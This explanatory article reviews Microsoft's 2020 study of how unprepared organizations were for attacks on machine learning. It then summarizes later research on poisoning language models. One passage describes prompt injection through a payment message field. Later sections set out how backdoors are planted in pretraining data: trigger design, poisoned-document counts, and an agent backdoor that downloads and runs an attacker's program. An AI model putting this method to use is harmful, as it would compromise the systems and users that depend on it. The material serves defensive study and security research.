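# Industry preparedness for attacks on machine learning: Microsoft's 2020 interview study and what followed

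## Attacks on machine learning and secure software development before 2020

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. This gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. They can tamper with the examples, or use the system's answers to work out information that its owner meant to keep private. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) reported that researchers had written more than 200 papers on adversarial machine learning in the previous two years.

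In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) asked 28 organizations that used machine learning whether they had acted on any of this. Most replied that they lacked the tools to secure their systems. All eight authors worked at Microsoft, and they compared the answers with the company's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security practices for each stage of building software that many other companies have since adopted in some form. Understanding the study therefore requires some knowledge of both the attacks and the SDL.

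### Where an attacker can strike

A bank might use machine learning to stop fraudulent card payments. It has records of millions of past payments, each with an amount, an hour, a merchant, a country, and a label, "fraud" or "honest", that the bank added once it knew the outcome. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The bank then uses the trained model, called a classifier, to give each new payment a fraud score, and blocks any payment that scores above a threshold. Every few weeks the bank retrains the model on recent payments, so the payments customers make this month become training data for the next version.

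Poisoning is tampering with the training data so that the trained model behaves worse or as the attacker wants. A fraud ring could open accounts at the bank and make hundreds of odd-looking payments that nobody disputes. The bank would label the payments legitimate, and the next version of the classifier would let similar payments through.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, to appear only when a chosen trigger is present. If the bank paid an outside firm to train its classifier, an employee there could make the model give a low score to any payment of one exact, unusual amount. The bank's accuracy tests would miss the backdoor because almost none of the test payments would be for that amount. Researchers built a model with a backdoor for American street signs, and it identified stop signs as speed limit signs only when a particular sticker was on them.

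An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. Using one is called evasion, and it does not involve changing the model. For example, a thief with a stolen card may vary the amount, time and merchant until the bank's model classifies the payment as legitimate.

Model theft means copying a model without its owner's consent, either by taking its files or by sending it many queries and fitting a copy to the answers. A fraudster with a copy of a bank's classifier could practise evading it in private, and a rival could avoid the cost of developing its own. One research team had already recovered a credit-risk model from BigML, a commercial machine learning service, with 1,150 queries in ten minutes.

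Two further attacks expose information about the people in the training data. Model inversion reconstructs private training data from a model's outputs. Someone who knew part of a customer's record could query the classifier repeatedly to work out a missing field, such as income. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers used a person's name and access to a face recognition model to reconstruct the person's face. The reconstruction was good enough for paid online workers to pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. Membership inference determines only whether a given record was in the training data, but that can still be damaging. If the bank had trained a model solely on customers it once investigated, confirming that a customer's record was in the training data would reveal that the bank had investigated them.

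Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in text that a language model reads to make the model act against its operator's or user's wishes. The bank's classifier is not a language model, so the attack doesn't apply to it. But suppose the bank later adds a language model to read the message field of each payment and write summaries for its fraud staff. A payer could type an instruction into that field telling the model to describe the payment as harmless.

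### The 2019 list and the case of Tay

Two Microsoft employees and three colleagues at Harvard compiled *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a catalogue that separates unintentional failures, in which a system produces a formally correct but unsafe result, from intentional ones caused by an adversary. The interviewers of 2020 later had each respondent pick the most harmful attack from the catalogue's eleven intentional failures.

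Six entries correspond to attacks in the bank example: poisoning, backdoors, model inversion, membership inference, adversarial examples (under the name "perturbation attack") and model stealing, which on this list covers copying by queries only. The other five are these:

- reprogramming a model, by means of crafted queries, to do a job its owner never intended;
- adversarial examples in the physical world, such as printed eyewear that defeats face recognition;
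- a malicious provider of machine learning services who recovers a customer's training data;
- an attack on the supply chain, in which someone tampers with a model that others download and build on;
- the use of ordinary software bugs in the programs on which a machine learning system depends.

For each entry, Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked whether the attacker violates access rules in the traditional technological sense, and for seven of the eleven they answered no. The fraud ring that poisons the bank's data sends payments as any customer does, and the person who steals the model by querying it requests scores in the normal way. Passwords and permissions do little to stop attackers who use only the access they are allowed.

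Microsoft had direct experience of poisoning. On Wednesday 23 March 2016, its research arm and its Bing search unit unveiled Tay, an experimental chatbot that conversed with people on Twitter. By Friday, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologized in a blog post for its "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Siva Kumar and colleagues explain in their 2019 list that Tay's developers fed some of its past conversations back into training, so hostile messages tainted later conversations. The attackers needed no special privileges, they add, only an account on the platform. Microsoft suspended the chatbot, and the 2020 study used Tay as its example of a poisoned system in public use.

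### Code Red and the Security Development Lifecycle

The SDL grew out of security problems in conventional software. In July 2001 Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), began to infect computers that ran Microsoft's web server, IIS. The server did not check the length of certain inputs, so an overlong one could spill into neighbouring memory and let the sender run commands, a flaw known as a buffer overflow. A security company, eEye, had published the flaw on 18 June, and the worm infected only servers that lacked Microsoft's patch. According to CAIDA, an internet research group that analysed the outbreak, the first version spread slowly because every infected machine tried the same list of addresses in the same order. An almost identical variant that chose addresses at random appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours.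 Siva Kumar and colleagues trace the outbreak to an error in a single line of code, in a component that ran by default.

A second worm, Nimda, followed the same year, and some customers began to reconsider their use of IIS, according to a January 2022 Microsoft retrospective. In January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to all employees that security was to come first. Accounts of what followed differ slightly. According to the 2020 study, Microsoft halted development of any new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known bugs. Gates gave a narrower account in a July 2002 email to customers, excerpted in CRN's *Gates Issues Security Progress Report*. He wrote that more than 8,500 engineers stopped development work while the company examined millions of lines of Windows source code. He had expected this to take 30 days, but it took nearly twice as long and cost more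 than $100 million. Similar reviews of Office and Visual Studio .NET were still under way that summer.

The halt squeezed into weeks what Microsoft then spread over the whole life of a product. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, set out the result phase by phase:

- **Requirements.** The product team gets a security adviser from a central security team and fixes its security goals.
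- **Design.** The team draws up a threat model: it lists what the software must protect, the routes by which someone could reach it, the likely harm and the countermeasures. It also keeps to a minimum the features that are exposed by default.
- **Implementation.** Developers follow coding standards, run static analysis tools (which scan source code for flaws without executing it), feed the program malformed inputs to see whether it breaks, and review each other's code.
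- **Verification.** With the software functionally complete, the team makes a concentrated round of further review and testing.
- **Release.** The central security team, which did not write the software, judges whether it is ready for customers.
- **Support.** The company investigates newly reported vulnerabilities, issues patches, and changes its tools or training so that the same mistake does not recur.

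Microsoft's security staff ranked threat modelling as the most valuable of these. They thought much less of penetration testing (hired or in-house attackers trying to break the finished product) as a way to achieve security, because finding flaws at that point meant the earlier phases had failed.

Siva Kumar and colleagues cite two comparisons as evidence that the process worked. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and by 91% from the database program SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005. The first figure matches a count by Jeff Jones, a security strategist at Microsoft, who compared the two systems' first years on sale. Microsoft fixed 36 flaws in Vista and left 30 open (66 in total), ITBusiness.ca reported, compared with 65 fixed and 54 open in XP (119 in total). But such a count covers only the flaws that somebody found, and people look harder at widely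 used software. One sceptic told SC Magazine that he knew of no business running Vista, so malware writers had no reason to bother with it.

David Litchfield of NGS Software, an outside company, compared Microsoft's databases with Oracle's and credited the SDL with SQL Server's low flaw count since 2002, because Microsoft fed what it learned from each mistake back into the process. Microsoft repeated his verdict in *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006). Lipner and Howard were more cautious in 2005, calling the early results encouraging but conclusive claims premature. Successive versions of a product differ in many ways besides the process that produced them, so the two percentages are consistent with the SDL working but do not isolate its effect.

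According to the 2020 study, 122 organizations had adopted the SDL in some form, including Google, IBM, Facebook and Netflix.

The SDL is based on the assumption that a security flaw is in the design or the code, where a reviewer or a scanning tool can find it and a patch can remove it. Code Red fits that assumption, but the bank's poisoned classifier does not, because every line of the program may be correct while the fault lies in the numbers that training produced. Microsoft had begun to adapt by late 2019. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that its engineers by then had a threat model to work through before putting a machine learning system into production, and that its incident responders, who detect, contain and investigate attacks, had a standard way to classify machine learning vulnerabilities.

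### Reasons to expect readiness by 2020

There were reasons to think that other organizations had also acted. Siva Kumar and colleagues begin with these, noting that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced attacks of some degree on their machine learning systems within about three years. They cite Tay for Microsoft. For the other three companies, they cite a paper on adversarial examples that survive in the physical world, another on music that interferes with a voice assistant's detection of its wake word, and an experimental study of Tesla's Autopilot. A security manager could take these as warnings, but the attackers in the last three cases were researchers publishing their methods, not criminals running a campaign.

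Google, Microsoft and IBM had each announced work on securing machine learning, separate from their ordinary security programs. In February 2019, the market research firm Gartner published its first report on adversarial machine learning and advised people in charge of applications to prepare for data corruption, model theft and adversarial samples.

Standards bodies and governments had also started work. According to the 2020 study, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was developing criteria for certifying the security of machine learning systems, and the European Union had issued a checklist for trustworthy AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology drafted a taxonomy of attacks, which *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites in its footnotes alongside the 2019 list. These efforts were still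 too early to put much pressure on companies to spend money.

Self-interest looks like a better reason. Siva Kumar and colleagues cited a projection that investment in machine learning would grow by 39% in 2020, and thought it natural for organizations to protect their "crown jewels". That reasoning holds only if the people responsible can see that a model and the server it runs on need different kinds of protection. In trials of the 2019 list, software developers and lawyers often matched the new attacks to ones they already knew, such as the theft of data from a network.

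## What Microsoft's interviews with 28 organizations asked and found

Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations across different industries, including Fortune 500 companies, smaller businesses, non-profits and government bodies, to learn to what extent they protected their machine learning systems, detected tampering and responded to attacks. Using the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) as a comparison, they listed twelve practices that were routine for ordinary software but missing or immature for machine learning.

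### The organizations and the interviews

At each organization, the interviewers wanted to talk to both the developer in charge of building machine learning models and the person responsible for securing the organization's infrastructure. In some organizations these people worked on different teams, in others on the same team, and in some one person did both jobs. Asking both made sense because each may know only part of the problem. In the bank example, the developer would know how often the fraud classifier is retrained and on which payments, and the security team would know who watches the network for intruders. It's quite possible that nobody in either group checks the payments for poisoning.

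Eighteen of the organizations were large, with more than 1,000 employees, and ten were small or medium-sized. Cybersecurity had ten organizations, healthcare five, government four, and consulting and banking two each. Social media analytics, publishing, agriculture, urban planning, food processing and translation had one each.

Sixteen organizations built their models with frameworks such as Keras, TensorFlow or PyTorch, which are libraries of ready-made code for training models. Ten used machine learning as a service, where a cloud provider such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google supplies the algorithms and runs them on its own computers. Two built their systems from scratch. These choices affect who can fix a weakness, because an organization that uses a framework controls the training data and the finished model, while a customer of a cloud service may not be able to see either.

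All 28 organizations knew the SDL from ordinary software, although the larger ones followed a more formal and better documented version. Siva Kumar and colleagues limited the study to organizations with relatively mature investments in machine learning, a few of which had built their whole business around AI. The interviewees' employers therefore already had some security routine and models worth attacking.

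The paper lists several limitations. Its 28 organizations may not represent everyone who uses machine learning. The sample has no startups and leans heavily towards security-sensitive fields, and most of the organizations are based and operate in the United States or Europe. The interviews covered only failures caused by malicious attackers, leaving out, for example, models that go wrong because conditions have changed since training. An organization could therefore take great care over accidental failures and still look unprepared in this study.

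### What the interviewees answered

All 28 organizations said that the security of their AI systems was important to their business productivity, but only six, all large organizations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to adversarial machine learning. The staffing answer is probably the better guide to priorities because it involves committing resources. One security analyst said that the top threats were spearphishing (fraudulent emails aimed at particular people) and malware, whereas adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

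Five of the 28 organizations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One interviewee called attacks on traditional software "a known unknown" and attacks on the organization's own models an "unknown unknown". A security team can prepare for a phishing email without knowing when it will arrive, because it knows what such emails look like and what they can do. Most of these organizations lacked that knowledge about attacks on models.

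Three organizations said that they secured their machine learning systems, 22 said that they did not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the 22 lacked the right tools and were looking for guidance. Security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to attacks on machine learning systems.

When respondents picked the most harmful attack from the 2019 list, poisoning came first with ten choices, ahead of model theft with six. Some of them explained their worries:

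- A medium-sized financial technology company used machine learning to suggest tips and financial products to its users, and feared inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay".
- A bank wanted to protect the client and employee information that went into its models, but had no plan for doing so.
- A large retailer ran a proprietary algorithm and worried that someone might reverse engineer it.

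Security analysts and developers also did not know what to expect during an attack. One machine learning engineer did not expect any system to be "immune from spoofing", but wanted to know how well it would perform, how confident its outputs would be and how it might fail. They also asked what the worst possible outcome would be if someone fooled the system. The engineer evidently had no threat model, which is meant to answer many of these questions.

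### Two mistaken expectations

Many of the security analysts expected the algorithms in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch to be inherently secure against adversarial manipulation and to have already withstood such attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that this expectation came from experience with traditional software, where analysts assume that companies like Google or Facebook test their libraries thoroughly before release.

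A framework supplies the training method, but the weaknesses often come from the data and the finished model. Even if Google's engineers had removed every bug from TensorFlow, it would still fit the bank's classifier to payments planted by a fraud ring, and a thief could still look for a payment that evades the trained classifier. Testing TensorFlow would reveal neither problem, because both depend on what the bank does with it.

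The frameworks didn't offer much advice on this in early 2020 either. All three had published best practices, but Siva Kumar and colleagues found that only TensorFlow provided consolidated guidance on traditional software attacks and links to tools for testing models against adversarial attacks.

The second expectation was that cloud providers would handle security. A respondent whose organization bought machine learning as a service said it expected the providers "to provide these robust algorithms and platforms". This is partly reasonable, because the provider controls the code and the servers, and a customer usually can't inspect or change them.

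But using a large provider did not rule out these attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted in their 2019 list that researchers had copied models from Amazon's service as well as BigML's. The customer also knows things that the provider doesn't. If the bank rented its fraud classifier from a cloud company, the company would have no obvious way to tell which accounts belonged to a fraud ring, and the bank would still have to decide what happens to a payment with a doubtful score. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), published a week before the study's presentation, likewise said that developers who built on cloud services had not realized that some of the security measures were their own job.

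In two of the attacks on the 2019 list, the attacker is a machine learning provider, which either recovers training data or plants a backdoor. Four of the 28 organizations chose backdoors as the most harmful attack. None chose recovery of training data, although ten relied on cloud services.

The interviews show that some experienced people held these two expectations in 2020, which is useful for anyone writing guidance, but they don't show how common the expectations were. Siva Kumar and colleagues write that "many" analysts trusted the frameworks but give no number, and their evidence on cloud providers is a general remark and one quotation.

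### Checking the counts

The study's most quoted statistic, which appears in its introduction, is that 25 of 28 organizations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The findings give 22 of 25, because three government organizations "abstained from answering this question satisfactorily". The introduction's figure is correct only if those three count as lacking the right tools.

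There is no good reason to count the three as unprepared. A government body may decline to discuss its defences because of secrecy rules, and an unsatisfactory answer could simply be vague. Leaving the three out gives 22 of 25 organizations lacking tools, or 88%. Counting them as unprepared gives 25 of 28, or 89%, and counting them as well equipped gives 22 of 28, or 79%. The headline is therefore wrong about what the organizations said, but most of them lacked tools under any of these counts.

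The error matters more for claims about governments. The study's sector table lists four government organizations. If three of them gave no usable answer, at most one could have reported being unprepared. Yet Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, told a security conference that almost 90% of "corporations and government entities" reported being unequipped. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) wrongly described all 28 organizations as businesses.

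The paper also describes the question in two different ways. The table that reports three "yes" and 22 "no" answers is headed "Do you secure your ML systems today", while the accompanying text is about having the right tools. A bank that limits how many queries each customer can send to its classifier might fairly say that it secures the system but lacks the right tools to do so properly. Siva Kumar and colleagues use the same 22 organizations for both statements. They do not describe what the three organizations that answered "yes" were doing, or whether it worked.

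Two of the study's five tables have the wrong total:

- **Sectors.** The sector table adds up to 29 organizations. According to the text, 22 were in security-sensitive fields and six in others, which makes 28, but the five security-sensitive rows of the table add up to 23. One organization may appear twice, for example as both a government body and a healthcare provider, or one of the rows may simply be wrong.
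- **Most harmful attack.** The choices also add up to 29, even though respondents could pick only one attack. Perhaps the developer and the security specialist at one organization disagreed and the interviewers recorded both answers, but the authors do not say so.

There were probably 28 organizations rather than 29. The table of sizes (18 and 10), the table of building methods (16, 10 and 2) and the sector count in the text all add up to 28.

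The sector table has no row for retail, so it is unclear where the retailer who worried about reverse engineering was counted. It also has no row for non-profits, although the authors say they interviewed some. Both could be under other headings, with the non-profits in healthcare or urban planning, for instance, and the retailer in food processing if it also makes food.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also write that organizations cared most about attacks that could lead to a breach of privacy, which fits poorly with the counts. Model inversion and membership inference, the two attacks in the table that most directly expose personal data, received seven choices together, while poisoning alone received ten. The researchers may have relied more on the conversations than on the forced choice, but they don't explain the difference.

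These slips don't change the broad picture. Poisoning would still rank ahead of model theft with one vote fewer, and one misplaced organization hardly alters the mix of sectors. But they are a reason not to rely on exact percentages, particularly in a sample where each organization accounts for almost four percentage points.

Microsoft wrote in its October 2020 post that the problem was not limited to smaller organizations. The study does not break down the answers on defences by size, but its counts support this claim. Only ten of the organizations were small or medium-sized, so even if all ten were among the 22 that answered "no", at least twelve large organizations also did, and size and money alone had evidently not made them ready.

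The staffing count shows that six organizations were prepared to commit people, but not how many people or for what work. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) describes them as six companies ready to dedicate staff to building robust models, which is narrower than anything in the original. A new employee could equally have worked on logging queries or planning for incidents.

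### What the authors leave out, and who they were

The freely available version of the study omits much of what a reader would need to repeat it. Siva Kumar and colleagues list only the questions that appear as table headings. They do not say when the interviews took place, how they found the organizations, or how many people they interviewed. Two people from each organization would have made 56, but in some organizations one person filled both roles.

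The paper also does not describe how the interviewers turned conversations into counts. Interview researchers usually explain this step, called coding. They define categories, assign each answer to one, and often have two people do so independently to see whether they agree. An explanation would have helped here, because an engineer who had read about one attack and one who had carried out several might both claim a "working knowledge" of the field. When a developer claimed this knowledge and the security specialist did not, the interviewers had to decide what to record for the organization.

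Lack of space may be part of the reason. Siva Kumar and colleagues presented the study on 21 May 2020 at IEEE's *3rd Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2020), which was attached to a major computer security conference and limited submissions to six pages plus one for references. The published paper fills exactly seven pages of the proceedings (69 to 75), and the twelve gaps take up a large part of the text. Submissions were due on 20 January 2020, so the interviews were probably finished by then. It is less clear when they began, because the 2019 list came out in November of that year but a first version was written the year before, and the interviewers could have used a draft.

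A more serious omission is how the organizations came to take part. Microsoft had tried out the 2019 list with 23 external partners, as well as with standards organizations and governments, and neither paper makes clear whether any of these were among the 28. If they were, some interviewees had met the attacks before, and the count of five organizations with working knowledge would overstate how common such knowledge is elsewhere. Organizations that agree to talk to Microsoft about AI security may also be more worried about the subject than most, or more advanced in it.

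Microsoft, whose employees conducted the study, has a commercial interest in the findings because it benefits if its customers conclude that they are unprepared. It sells machine learning as a service. Ten of the organizations used such services, and the study's first example of one is Microsoft's Cognitive API. Microsoft also sells security software, including Sentinel, a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects records of activity from across an organization so that analysts can search them for signs of attack. The study recommends that machine learning systems send their records to SIEM systems.

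The interviewees also had reasons to slant their answers. Some may have played down their weaknesses in front of a supplier. Others may have exaggerated them in the hope of getting help, and the paper does report that organizations were asking for guidance. It isn't possible to tell which effect was stronger.

Although it came from Microsoft, the study does not read much like a sales document. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite Microsoft's own chatbot Tay as a failure, and they credit Google's TensorFlow with better security guidance than the other frameworks. They also credit Facebook with the first AI red team in industry. A red team attacks its own organization's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Most of their proposals are for shared resources that no single company would own, such as a public catalogue of attacks. They thank researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and Harvard, among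 others, for discussions, which may have improved the argument but do not verify the interview data.

The best-supported finding is that in 2020 many capable organizations lacked defences for their machine learning systems that they themselves considered adequate. The sample arguably strengthens this finding, because ten of the organizations were in cybersecurity and all of them knew the SDL, so they were probably ahead of the average company. But people who understand security may also set a higher standard for "the right tools" and admit more readily that they fall short of it. Treating 88% as an estimate for industry as a whole would be unwise without knowing how Microsoft recruited the organizations.

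An organization could also lack tools without neglecting security. Software for testing models against some attacks existed, including CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, but there was little for model theft, model inversion or membership inference. Siva Kumar and colleagues end by quoting a 2019 talk by Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on these attacks. Carlini compared the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon put that subject on a mathematical footing in the 1940s, because researchers kept breaking each other's defences with ease. An organization with money to spend in 2020 could have bought or built some protection, but in many areas no reliable protection was available.

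### The twelve engineering gaps

The second half of the study is mainly for researchers. Siva Kumar and colleagues compare the security resources engineers have for ordinary software with those they have for machine learning during development, preparation for deployment and an actual attack. They argue that the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) allows for imperfect solutions, and that machine learning could benefit from the same approach.

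The first eight gaps concern developers and machine learning engineers. The last four concern incident responders.

| Stage | Gap in machine learning | What ordinary software security had in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Curated repository of attacks | ATT&CK, a searchable catalogue of attackers' techniques from the American non-profit MITRE |
| Development | Secure coding practices | Established rules for languages such as Python, Java and C |
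| Development | Static and dynamic analysis | Tools that look for flaws in source code or in a running program |
| Development | Auditing and logging | Automatic records of important events, such as the start of a new process |
| Development | Detection and monitoring | SIEM systems, and detection rules that analysts share in a common format |
| Deployment | Automated security tools | Security checks at each step between writing code and releasing it |
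| Deployment | Red teaming | Independent teams that attack critical systems to find weaknesses |
| Deployment | Transparency centres | Secure sites where outsiders can inspect a company's source code |
| Under attack | Tracking and scoring vulnerabilities | CVE, a public register of flaws, and CVSS, a standard score of their severity |
| Under attack | Incident response plans | Known steps for finding and isolating infected machines |
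| Under attack | Forensics | Methods for tracing the cause of an attack and the people behind it |
| Under attack | Repair and patching | Regular security updates, such as Microsoft's "Patch Tuesday" |

The paper describes itself as a compendium of the pain points that typical software organizations encounter, but its twelve gaps are tied less closely to the interviews than that description suggests. Only the first gap includes a count: five organizations had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. The paper does not report how many interviewees asked for forensic methods or transparency centres, and it does not rank the gaps by urgency. The list is best read as the judgement of experienced security engineers who had the interviews in mind.

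Some gaps are also harder to close than others. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out that a common database of machine learning vulnerabilities would be easy to set up, but that nobody had worked out how to score them. Repairing models was harder still. Microsoft suspended Tay after it was poisoned, but a company can't always suspend a model that already runs on customers' own devices. Even where engineers can replace a model, Siva Kumar and colleagues saw no clear way to confirm that the new one performs as well as the old and no longer has the same weakness.

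## Poisoning and model theft: the two attacks practitioners feared most

Poisoning and model theft came first and second when Microsoft's interviewers asked which attack would affect each organization most. Siva Kumar and colleagues published the count for all eleven intentional failures on the 2019 list:

| Attack | Choices | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | Influence over the model's behaviour |
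| Model theft (by queries) | 6 | A copy of the model |
| Model inversion | 4 | Private training data |
| Backdoors | 4 | Influence over the model's behaviour |
| Membership inference | 3 | Private facts about people in the training data |
| Adversarial examples | 2 | A wrong answer to a chosen input |
| Reprogramming a model | 0 | Use of the model for another job |
| Adversarial examples in the physical world | 0 | A wrong answer about a real object |
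| Recovery of training data by a malicious provider | 0 | Private training data |
| Supply-chain attacks | 0 | Influence over models that others build on |
| Exploiting software dependencies | 0 | Access to the system that runs the model |

### How the question shaped the ranking

The interviewers took each respondent through the list of attacks and then allowed only one choice, so the results don't show second choices. Even if all ten organizations that chose poisoning thought model theft was almost as harmful, only six would have chosen model theft. The results may understate concern about adversarial examples in the physical world for the same reason. Siva Kumar and colleagues write that the attack "resonated with the respondents", but nobody chose it, perhaps because these organizations had no cars or drones to protect.

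Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked respondents only about an attack's impact on the business, although they explain in their discussion of red teams that risk depends on likelihood as well. A bank could therefore name poisoning as the worst attack on the list but spend its security budget on phishing because it thought poisoning very unlikely.

Combining similar attacks changes the order again. Model inversion and membership inference both expose personal data, and together they have seven choices, one more than model theft. Poisoning and backdoors both corrupt a model before anyone uses it, and together they have 14. If the interviewers had offered only three headings, the top two would have nearly tied, with 14 choices for corrupting a model and 13 for extracting something from it (the model itself or its training data). Fooling a model with an altered input would have had two.

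The financial technology company that feared inappropriate recommendations mentioned Tay, and Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's fame partly explains why poisoning ranked first. That seems plausible, because only five of the 28 organizations had a working knowledge of these attacks, and the others may have relied on the one example they remembered. The bank that wanted to protect client and employee information sounds more worried about inversion or membership inference, and the retailer with a proprietary algorithm sounds more worried about theft. But the paper does not identify which attack each quoted organization chose.

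Appel (2025) reviewed the literature in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* and reported that most research on attacks deals with evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. In the 2020 count, two respondents chose evasion with ordinary adversarial examples as the attack they feared most.

### How poisoning works

Suppose the bank's fraud classifier has learned to distrust large night-time payments to new merchants. The bank's records contain 40 such payments, of which 30 were fraudulent, so the classifier gives the next one a fraud score of 75%. The bank blocks anything above 50%. A fraud ring could get round this in five steps:

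1. The ring opens accounts at the bank and sets up a few merchants.
2. It makes 35 large night-time payments from its accounts to its merchants. Nobody disputes them, because the ring is on both sides.
3. After the usual waiting period, the bank labels all 35 payments honest.
4. The bank retrains its classifier. The records now contain 75 payments of this type, of which 30 were fraudulent, and the score falls to 40%.
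5. The ring makes similar payments with stolen cards, and the bank lets them through.

A real classifier weighs many features together instead of counting one group of payments, but the principle is similar. The ring only has to outweigh the 40 records that resemble its own, and the number of other payments the bank has on file matters little. Ten million daytime grocery purchases would not push the score back up to 75%, because they contain no information about large payments at night.

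An attacker can plant a backdoor through training data by choosing a trigger so rare that hardly any clean examples pair it with the correct output.

### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Language models made poisoning a greater concern because they learn from text that anyone can publish. Developers pretrain a model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions. Earlier experiments on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. This assumption made larger models look safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write much more to reach the same share.

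Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would work instead. They came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, gave the 2019 talk quoted in the Microsoft paper.

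The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. According to Anthropic's summary, each document opened with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended in several hundred random tokens. They aimed to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

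Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, to see whether the amount of clean text alone made a difference. They ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output, a score of how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant the output had visibly deteriorated.

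With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, every size of model finished training with a rise of more than 200. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share more than 20 times smaller. In Anthropic's charts, the larger models seem to have needed slightly fewer poisoned documents. The 600-million-parameter models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 150 to 250 of them, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models after roughly 100 to 125.

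Other experiments gave similar results:

- **A different backdoor.** Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples it had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.
- **Fine-tuning.** They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack required. They repeated part of this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service.

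These results are strong evidence against the idea that a larger training set dilutes the poison, but weaker evidence that 250 documents would be enough for a serious attack. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. The largest model they tested was also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model follow a complicated plan to steal data.

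A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more harmful backdoor, one that would make an agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then fine-tuned each on clean data to work as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer.

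The backdoor survived the clean training. When the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on a target's computer, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the smaller agents. A trigger made of rare characters, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent read, worked on 10.5% of requests with the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks, so a standard quality test would not have exposed the backdoor.

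Hu and colleagues wrote the poison both as imitation conversations, in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, and as ordinary-looking technical texts, which stated that the trigger called for the command. The technical texts worked far better (92.7% against 3.2% for the file-path trigger in the largest agent). They are also harder to filter out, because they have no unusual format to search for.

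But the 0.1% of training text poisoned in the main experiments must have been about 500,000 documents, since Hu and colleagues report that 2,500 made up 0.0005%. The rare-character trigger worked on 1.4% of requests with only 2,500 poisoned documents and on 0.8% with twenty times as many, but each figure comes from a single run, so neither is reliable. All three models also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not test whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as the training set grows.

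The number of poisoned examples needed probably depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies hidden commands in agents built from freely downloadable models, reports the same pattern as Souly and colleagues but a higher threshold, based on 161 fine-tuning runs on one 4-billion-parameter model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and attacks commonly succeeded only from about 1,000. Too many poisoned examples also caused problems for the attacker, because once they outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor tended to activate without its trigger.

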